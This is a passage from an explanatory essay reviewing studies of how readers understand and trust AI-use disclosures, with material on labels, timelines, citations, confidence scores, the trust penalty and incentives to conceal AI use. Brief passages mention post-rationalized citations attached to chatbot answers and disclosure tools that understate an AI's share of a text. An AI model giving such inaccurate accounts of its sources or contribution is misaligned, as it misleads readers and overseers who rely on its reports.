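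Other readers have pictured a much smaller role for AI. The University of Kansas's *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes an experiment with one article about the sweetener aspartame and five bylines. One was "written by staff writer". Three others added that the writer had used an artificial intelligence "tool", "assistance" or "collaboration", and the last was "written by artificial intelligence". Readers' ideas of what AI had done varied widely whichever byline they saw. Most thought people had been the main contributors, while some thought AI had helped with the research or written a first draft for a person to edit. Readers suspected AI even when the byline was "written by staff writer", because it didn't name a person.

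Four of the five bylines mentioned a staff writer, which may explain much of the difference from Altay and Gilardi's result. Either way, "tool", "assistance" and "collaboration" did not work as three steps on a scale. A publisher might choose "collaboration" to disclose a larger role for AI than "assistance" suggests, but readers would be unlikely to notice the difference.

A stronger contrast in wording does have an effect. In the journal *Journalism*, Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider compared the labels "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than messages with either of the other labels. They evidently distinguished "generated" from the two weaker terms. But credibility ratings can't show what they thought AI had done to an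 "AI-influenced" text, which could be anything from suggesting the topic to rewriting it completely.

Readers can misread percentages as well as words, though percentages look more exact. One participant in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) read instructions for industrial equipment with a note that AI had edited about 10% of the text. The participant supposed that AI had "identified and filled in missing parts" of a person's work. Rewording a tenth of the instructions differs from adding steps the writer had left out, and anyone operating the equipment would want to know which had happened. The percentage didn't prevent this reading, though a single comment doesn't show how common it is.

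A full sentence can be just as vague as a single term. According to a one-line label in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an AI tool added "an extra layer to the editing process", which could mean corrected commas or altered claims. The longer version mentions structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking, so a reader would at least know what kinds of change to expect. The researchers used the labels in an eye-tracking study of attention and mental effort, but a reader can look at a label for a long time either because it is informative or because it is confusing.

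### Four displays of the same history

Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, came closer to a proper test of understanding, because they produced the articles themselves and knew what the AI had done. They first held workshops in which ten designers and researchers sketched ways to show how a journalist and an AI had shared the work on a news article. The workshops yielded 69 designs, 29 static and 40 interactive, including stamps, gauges, sliders and pop-ups. Kusters and colleagues built four of them:

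- The text notice names the AI model and describes what it and the journalist contributed.
- The role-based timeline shows person and robot icons in the order in which they worked, with a short explanation underneath.
- The task-based timeline shows five stages of producing an article and uses a sparkle symbol to indicate work with AI. Details appear when the reader moves the mouse over a stage.
- The chatbot offers a menu of set questions about the model and about who did what.

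The articles were two BBC news stories, each in two versions. For the mostly human version, ChatGPT wrote a new headline for the original story and made small style changes. For the mostly AI version, it received only the headline and wrote a 400-word article. Each of the 32 readers saw each of the four articles with each of the four displays, 16 combinations, and judged each time how the journalist and the AI had shared the work. The researchers sorted the answers into "human", "blend" and "AI".

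Readers usually recognized which kind of article they had, whatever the display. But for mostly human articles, the role-based timeline made readers see more AI involvement than the other displays did, with the odds of an answer closer to "AI" between 3.5 and 5 times as high. For mostly AI articles, the task-based timeline made readers see more human involvement than the text notice or the chatbot did. This second shift is less certain, because the reported confidence intervals include no effect.

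Both errors moved readers towards an even split. One reader said the role-based timeline "gives you the idea that the roles are done half half". A row of icons gives each step the same space, however much work it involved. If the resident drafted the letter, the assistant rewrote it and the resident checked it, the timeline would show two person icons and one robot icon, although the assistant supplied the wording of three of the five sentences.

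Kusters and colleagues conclude that the text notice communicated the collaboration least well. Readers rated it worst for explaining specific steps and below both timelines for giving an overview. Many found it dull, and one compared it to a legal disclaimer. But readers judged the overall share more accurately with the text than with the role-based timeline for mostly human articles, and more accurately than with the task-based timeline for mostly AI ones. They gave all four displays similar ratings for showing who had contributed what. The case against the text is therefore that it was dull and explained the process poorly, not that it misled readers about the amount.

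The interactive displays also had drawbacks. Readers rated the chatbot as the most informative but also the hardest to understand, and they spent an average of 150 seconds on each trial with it, compared with 110 to 116 seconds for the others. Nine of the 32 readers didn't realize that the task-based timeline responded to the mouse, so they missed its hidden details and would have seen roughly where AI was involved but not what it did.

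The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of understanding. Each reader saw the same article four times, so a reader who had learned its history from the text notice could remember it when the timeline appeared. The researchers did not ask for a judgment before showing the display, so it is unclear how much readers could guess from the article alone. In interviews, seven readers said they could not tell at first that AI was involved, while six had already expected what the displays showed. Most importantly, no article had an intermediate history, so "blend" was an available answer but never the right one.

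### Whether users open citations

Users can often check a chatbot's claim by opening the page the chatbot cites. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users for *When Should I Trust This?*. About 95% reported checking answers at least some of the time, and looking at the sources was among the most common methods. Recordings of what people do in experiments suggest that they don't check very often.

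In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT any questions they liked and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%.

The citations still raised trust. Relevant ones raised it more than random ones, but even random web addresses, taken from other participants' questions, led to higher ratings than no citations. Five citations were no more convincing than one. The researchers had found the relevant citations by running a web search on each finished answer, so even these were post-rationalized by design and had played no part in producing the answers.

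He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, found less evidence of this effect. They had 394 people write a short essay on a disputed policy question using an AI search tool. Some participants saw the tool's sources in one of four layouts, and others saw no sources. Showing sources made little difference to how credible, satisfying or useful people found the tool. The difference between the two experiments' results may arise because Ding and colleagues asked for a rating after every answer, when the citations were fresh in mind, while He and Liu asked once, at the end of the session.

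They agree that people rarely look further. Most of He and Liu's participants never clicked on a source, and the average was 0.32 to 0.85 clicks per session, depending on the layout. People moved the mouse over source cards about 25 times when the cards were always visible, and about four or five times when they had to open a list or point at a number. Some of the 25 may have been accidental, since a mouse crossing the screen is likely to pass over a large card.

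People neglect sources even when their task is to judge an answer. In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They pointed at or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each system's references, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Participants in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) did spend longer on their first task when the answer had references, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed invalid ones.

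Sources can help people who do use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether answers included clickable sources and whether they included explanations. According to a summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing web search results beside an answer helped people detect false statements. The resident would probably benefit more from seeing the relevant sentence of the bus report next to the passenger figure than from a link to a long document.

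Layout also seems to matter more when people have to work with the sources. He and Liu (2026) report a related experiment in *Seeing to Think?*, in which 372 participants had to cite at least four sources in their essays. As the AI's answers included more citations, participants who saw the sources in a sidebar beside the sentences citing them scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence than those with other layouts. However, software graded the essays, and few people who read a chatbot's answer have to write an essay.

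These experiments measured trust, clicks, reliance and the quality of people's work, but not whether users think the model took its answer from the cited page. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed seemed to think so, saying that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A post-rationalized citation would mislead anyone who reads links this way.

### Confidence scores and coloured phrases

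An application can show an estimate of an answer's reliability instead of linking to evidence. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared several ways of doing this. Participants preferred a version that coloured every phrase according to a factuality score, and found its answers easier to check than plain ones. The colours raised trust overall, but people who started with a high opinion of the model's accuracy lowered it when the colours exposed errors.

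A coloured phrase shows people where to look, which a single score for the whole answer can't do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but didn't improve their decisions. If two answers both have a score of 80% and one is wrong, the score doesn't show which.

People also disagree about what a confidence score measures. Warren and colleagues' interviewees gave at least four meanings to a figure such as "85% confident":

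- There is an 85% chance that the answer is correct.
- 85% of the answer is correct.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer, so the user doesn't need to.

Several people switched between meanings within one interview. The third meaning is a problem for graded disclosure because readers who adopt it take an estimate of whether a statement is true as a claim about where it came from. The assistant could be almost certain of the London date because it learned the date in training, but a user might conclude that the date came almost entirely from the bus report.

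Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a drug. Some answers were wrong, such as the advice to water a snake plant every day. Participants saw either no indicator or one of several kinds, including high or low confidence and icons for sources. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right.

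People who saw a confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. A meaningless label therefore changed people's judgments about as much as the answer's correctness did, although neither changed them much. The indicator's style (a word, a percentage or a sentence in the answer) had no detectable effect on the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers. Participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open any sources, so the experiment shows only how people react to the indicators at first sight.

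These indicators concern truth, and their colours or percentages don't distinguish a quotation from a paraphrase or a remembered fact. An application that coloured the bus letter by origin would need different colours and a clear key. Otherwise, a user who had seen confidence colours elsewhere might think a green label on the quoted passenger figure meant the figure was true, when it meant only that the figure matched the report.

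### How many grades the evidence supports

Grades are useful only if readers can tell them apart, and the evidence supports two: "a person did most of this" and "AI did most of this". Kusters and colleagues' readers could usually distinguish the two in every display. The other experiments fit the same division. Altay and Gilardi's readers reacted alike to the weak and medium definitions but differently to the strong one, and Merle and colleagues' participants judged "AI-generated" more harshly than both milder terms.

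A third grade for text with no AI involvement is sensible, but it needs explicit wording, because readers who saw the label "written by staff writer" still suspected AI. An intermediate grade for an even mixture might also work, but Kusters and colleagues never showed readers a mixed article. There is no comparable evidence for the five levels of the writers' scale or the nine grades of the Drupal module, which may still be useful for records that readers never see.

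A larger study could find how many levels readers can tell apart by preparing texts at all five levels, showing each with its label, and asking readers which description fits. Suppose that 50 out of 100 readers put a level-two text at level two and 45 put it at level three, and that a level-three text produces almost the same split. Readers would then barely be distinguishing the two levels, and the publisher should merge them, or rewrite their definitions and test again. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that a one-sentence definition can considerably change how people read a label, so better wording might well help readers distinguish more levels.

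Less is known about how readers understand labels for the *kind* of contribution. None of these experiments tested whether readers understand "verbatim", "paraphrase", "invention" or "light edit" as a category, and the closest evidence for each falls well short of such a test.

| Category | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked seeing excerpts from a source | They gave a preference and did not have to identify copied words |
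| Paraphrase | None | Everything |
| Invention | Phrases coloured by factuality score | A phrase can have a low score and still be true, or have a source |
| Light edit | Kusters and colleagues' mostly human articles, which had a new headline and small changes of style | Readers judged AI's share and its role in various tasks, but saw no "light edit" label |

Like "confidence", these terms need testing even though they seem ordinary. Readers could take "quoted" to mean "true", although an exact quotation from a mistaken report is still mistaken. They could also take "paraphrased" to mean that someone had checked the meaning, and "no source found" to mean that the statement is false.

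The bus letter would make a reasonable test. One group would read it with no labels, another with a label on each sentence, and a third with labels and a short definition of each. The questions should require participants to use the labels, since repeating them would show only that participants had read them. For example, researchers could ask which sentences would lose all their evidence if the city withdrew its bus report. Participants who understood the labels would choose the passenger figure and the sentence about former car users. If the labels had only made participants more suspicious, they might choose all five sentences.

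## Trust, and the incentive to under-report

A resident who knows exactly what the assistant did and can explain it clearly may still prefer not to. If the council official thinks less of people who use AI, an honest note weakens the letter, so the resident is tempted to write "AI checked my spelling" instead of "AI wrote three of the five sentences".

Researchers sometimes call this loss of trust the transparency penalty. How it varies with the AI's share of the work matters as much as its size. Writers gain by reporting a smaller share if the penalty grows with that share, but if any mention of AI reduces trust by about the same amount, they gain most by not disclosing it at all.

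### Disclosed shares from 0 to 100 per cent

The most finely graded test is *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, by Hiroki Nakano and colleagues. They had 261 people in Japan read texts such as a thank-you letter or a news report and rate the supposed author on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and highlighted that share of the sentences. Participants rated the author again, which gave 990 before-and-after comparisons.

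Ratings of the writer fell further on every quality as the disclosed AI share rose. Competence fell least, a little over half as steeply as trustworthiness. Writers of personal messages lost more trust and likability than writers of factual texts, and this extra loss did not detectably grow with the AI share. Disclosing even a small share may therefore hurt the writer of a personal letter. One participant, told that AI accounted for 10% of an apology, doubted its sincerity because the writer had used AI "even just a little".

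Readers who rated their own AI skills highly were more tolerant of large AI shares. Participants' comments also changed with the share. Of 183 comments describing the AI use as appropriate or merely assistive, 125 were about texts with an AI share below half. Of 103 complaints about a lack of human effort, 77 were about texts with a share of half or more.

The percentages were fictional. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers had only made minor corrections. This design isolates the effect of the announcement well, because texts with a high announced share were no worse than the others. But it can't show whether readers were right to change their minds. One participant, told that a report contained no AI text, praised its author as "intelligent, capable, and sincere". Asking the same questions just before and after the announcement may also have exaggerated the effect, since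 it can make participants think their answers should change.

### One line or a full paragraph

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, by Pooja Prajod and colleagues, also looked at readers' behavior. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and after every four articles they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
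|---|---|---|---|
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Source checks per 100 articles | 31 | 42 | 46 |
| Average trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |

The apparently large fall in subscriptions is uncertain, because 28% is only 10 of 36 decisions and the overall difference from no notice narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was clearer when the detailed notice described the articles as mainly AI-generated, which cut subscriptions to 22%. Trust scores fell for lifestyle articles but not for political ones.

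Everyone read the articles without notices first, so fatigue or familiarity with the task could explain some of the change from 50%. Order can't explain the gap between the one-line and detailed notices, because both appeared in the same later sessions, but that comparison is between two small groups of different people. The detailed notices also promised human review, gave an address for reporting errors and, for lightly edited articles, described a broader role for AI. Readers may have reacted to any of these differences.

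The researchers recruited 40 people but excluded six who missed or skipped a notice. The results therefore apply to readers who notice disclosures, and the average effect on an ordinary audience would probably be smaller.

When the remaining 34 saw both versions, 22 preferred the detailed notice and 11 preferred the one-line notice. Eight of those 11 suggested a short notice that expands on request. A publisher may therefore lose subscribers by giving readers the detail they say they want.

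In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter started requiring creators to disclose how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects from the year before the rule and the year after. Relative to other projects, AI-related ones raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers after the rule. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by keywords, and many of these never disclosed any AI use, so a general decline in enthusiasm for AI products could explain part of the fall.

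Disclosures that described a large role for AI did worse, while specific, personal ones did better. Excessive enthusiasm also hurt. Online experiments with edited versions of real disclosures found the same pattern in people's willingness to pledge money. Creators therefore do best by describing a small role precisely, which encourages them to be specific but also to understate a large role.

### Simple labels and being found out

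In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated human-written news, travel, health and joke texts, each randomly labelled with a person's name, the name "with AI assistance", or "AI-generated". The labels had no detectable effect on how original or trustworthy the texts seemed, but they changed opinions of the author. Participants rated the author's qualifications 3.34 out of 5 with a name alone, 3.26 with AI assistance and 3.23 with the AI-generated label.

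The differences are small, and about three-quarters of the drop came with the first mention of AI. If that pattern holds generally, a writer who has admitted to some help loses little more by admitting to a lot, and the main temptation is not to mention AI at all.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which readers were told truthfully how texts had been written. People wrote 407 essays and stories alone, with ChatGPT as an editor, or starting from a ChatGPT draft. Another 786 people rated the texts, and about half of these raters were told how each one had been written. Disclosure lowered ratings of both essays and stories that ChatGPT had drafted. When ChatGPT had only edited the text, disclosure lowered ratings of stories but had no clear effect on essays.

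Disclosure also reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted essays among the top-rated 10%, which would matter to anyone competing for a job or a prize. But without disclosure, ChatGPT-drafted texts were rated higher than unaided ones, and Li and colleagues note that they may have kept an advantage even with it. Writers chose how to work, so differences between them could explain that advantage. Both 2024 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since writing with AI has become much more common and the second used GPT-3.5.

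Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, mostly comparing disclosure with silence. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

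Exposure is therefore a reason to be honest only if it is likely. Undetected AI use may carry no penalty. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for AI-altered posts without labels. In a later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosure can encourage concealment and disadvantage people who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is equally good.

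### How often people disclose, and what they admit to

Writers may also sincerely believe they have nothing to disclose. Fang and colleagues estimated that writers' odds of considering disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than readers' when the writer had let the AI take the lead. They estimated that this gap almost disappeared when the writer had steered the AI closely. Both groups thought disclosure more necessary when the writer couldn't have produced similar work alone or had used the AI's text with few changes. The writer's level of effort made no detectable difference.

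How often authors disclose AI use depends heavily on whether anyone asks them to. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that encouraged a separate section for them. The figure was 40% for papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that let authors use a checklist instead. In engineering journals, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found statements of AI use in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. These were concentrated at Elsevier, a publisher that asks for a separate declaration.

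These percentages include papers whose authors used no AI, so they can't show how many AI users failed to disclose it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) measures this more directly. The detector Pangram flagged about 9% of new newspaper articles as partly or fully AI-generated, and a manual check of 200 flagged articles found that 96.5% of the authors had disclosed nothing. Some flags may have been false alarms, but these would have to be extremely common to explain a figure that high.

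*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a similar gap at *JAMA Network Open*. As of March 2025, a detector flagged 11.2% of publications there, but only a few acknowledged AI use, despite the journal's disclosure policy. The detector flagged only 40% of the papers that did acknowledge AI use. Either the detector missed AI text in the others, or their authors had used too little to trigger it.

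People who do disclose mostly report minor help. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. The 109 researchers they surveyed considered disclosure much more important for synthetic data than for editing. The gap doesn't necessarily show under-reporting, since far more authors need editing than synthetic data.

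*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives better evidence of under-reporting. In a small sample of authors who disclosed AI use, about 80% reported proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% reported generating text. The gap is much smaller in surveys that ask researchers how they use AI. Authors who generate text may not be disclosing it, or may be describing it as editing.

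Some disclosures don't seem to describe the work at all. The same three-paragraph statement, which Pangram classified as AI-generated, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. According to the statement, the authors used AI only to improve the language, and it had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. It is hard to believe that 95 groups of authors used AI in exactly the same way, though the statement could be true of every paper.

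Honesty about light editing may still benefit writers in some settings. Mohapatra and Pruthi summarize *LLM or Human?* (2026), in which research abstracts described as human-written and AI-edited received the highest ratings for clarity. Readers speculated about where the text had come from when nothing was disclosed. Disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trust.

### When concealment pays

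Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model the choice facing someone who posts AI-generated content on a platform that requires disclosure. After removing the production costs and platform fees that apply either way, the two options are worth:

disclose: fv

conceal: β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v

Here v is the content's value to readers who don't know that AI made it, and f is the fraction of that value that remains after the content is labelled. The platform's detector catches concealed AI content with probability β. A creator who is caught keeps only a further fraction k of the content's value and pays a penalty p.

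Suppose content is worth 100 without an AI label and 70 with one, and being caught concealing AI use reduces its value by a further fifth, to 56. If the detector catches 60% of concealed AI use and there is no penalty, concealment yields an average of 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 100 = 73.6. This is more than the 70 from disclosure, so the creator does better by hiding the AI use, even though being caught is worse than disclosing. A penalty of more than 6 for being caught would make disclosure the better choice.

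If readers mind AI less and a label reduces the value only to 90, disclosure yields more even without a penalty, 90 against 83.2. When all three strategies occur in the model, creators disclose AI use if their readers mind it least, conceal it if their readers mind it more, and avoid AI if their readers mind it most.

In one model, mandatory disclosure increases transparency but lowers creators' total profit compared with detection alone. The platform's best penalty for failing to disclose falls to zero once AI content becomes good enough, because enforcement then reduces the value of material that earns the platform money. If the model is right, platforms will lose interest in enforcing disclosure as AI improves.

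One objection to disclosure rules is that honest labelling helps people who conceal their AI use, because it may encourage readers to assume that unlabelled work is human. Wu and colleagues assume an extreme version of this in their model, where readers value undetected AI content as if they had no suspicion. Real readers are warier, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that suspicion can fall on any Amazon title whose origin nobody can verify. Concealment therefore also harms writers who used no AI and can't prove it.

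If readers are suspicious of people who don't disclose their AI use, that could, in principle, encourage honesty. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes an argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom that firms will reveal the quality of their products because rational customers assume the worst about firms that don't. If the same argument applied to letters, people who used no AI would prove it first. People who had used AI only to correct their spelling would then say so, to avoid being taken for heavier users. The next-lightest users would follow, until only people who had delegated everything had a reason to stay silent, and readers could infer from their silence that they had done so.

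This argument favours graded disclosure over a single label, which covers both a corrected comma and a generated letter and so gives light users little reason to disclose. But the grades need proof, because without it someone who did no writing could also claim light editing. The argument also depends on readers treating light use more leniently. Nakano and colleagues found that they do, while the 1,641-person experiment found little difference between "assisted" and "generated".

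### Whether readers are right to trust AI text less

A trust penalty for AI use may be deserved. Russell and colleagues found that newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinated claims than articles classified as human. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because its use was more common at smaller local papers, which may have fewer people to check facts. Even so, readers would have been right on average to trust the flagged articles less.

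Readers can reasonably trust a sender less for using AI, even when every word of the message is true. An apology or a letter to a friend in hospital is partly a sign that the sender took the trouble to write it. Whether AI wrote it is therefore relevant to the reader, and a system that hid this to protect the sender would be misleading.

For most other writing, a general loss of trust is too broad a response. The council official should doubt the forty-hour figure, which has no source, but has no reason to doubt the passenger figure quoted from the city's own report. A sentence-by-sentence disclosure could show the official which figure to doubt. The labels in the 1,641-person experiment had the opposite effect, damaging the author's reputation without changing judgments of the text. Extra source-checking, as in Prajod and colleagues' experiment, is a better response, although their participants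 cited interest in the topic as a reason more often than trust.

### Automatic reports and vendors' incentives

An application could remove the resident's choice by attaching a report automatically. In the numerical example, raising the chance of detection from 60% to 95% lowers the value of concealment from 73.6 to 58.2, below the 70 for disclosure. The resident could still use a different assistant and retype the result. A vendor that introduced compulsory reports might also lose customers to one that didn't.

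Automatic reports of AI use can also expose personal facts about the writer. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that disclosing AI translation may reveal that a researcher is not a native English speaker, which could bias reviewers, and they suggest hiding such disclosures during review. They also see a benefit for honest authors, who could use an earlier disclosure as evidence if a detector's error led to an accusation that they broke a venue's rules.

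In an article for The Conversation (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement through tools such as AI detectors can motivate people to comply with a mandatory policy. But detectors raise false alarms, so this would put some people who used no AI at risk of being wrongly accused. Schilke and Reimann also propose making AI use normal and accepted at work, which could reduce the loss of trust from disclosing it. It is encouraging that AI-literate readers in Japan were more tolerant, but Reimann told Ober that trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often.

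Taking the choice away from writers gives more power to the company that designs the report. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* argues that AI firms have an incentive to maximize signs of trustworthiness rather than trustworthiness itself. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) explains why companies may exaggerate their use of AI when those claims are easy to make and hard to check. Neither paper measures whether vendors misreport an AI's share of a text, but the same reasoning applies to them.

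Whether a vendor is tempted to overstate or understate the AI's share depends on its customers. A company selling coding agents to managers benefits from a high percentage of AI-written code, because it makes the product look productive, while a company selling a writing assistant to students benefits from a low one. Grammarly's former headline "75% Typed by a Human", for text that its own AI had rephrased, understated the AI's share, as a student would prefer. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate. Outsiders can catch such errors only if the vendor publishes its counting rules and lets users export the underlying log.
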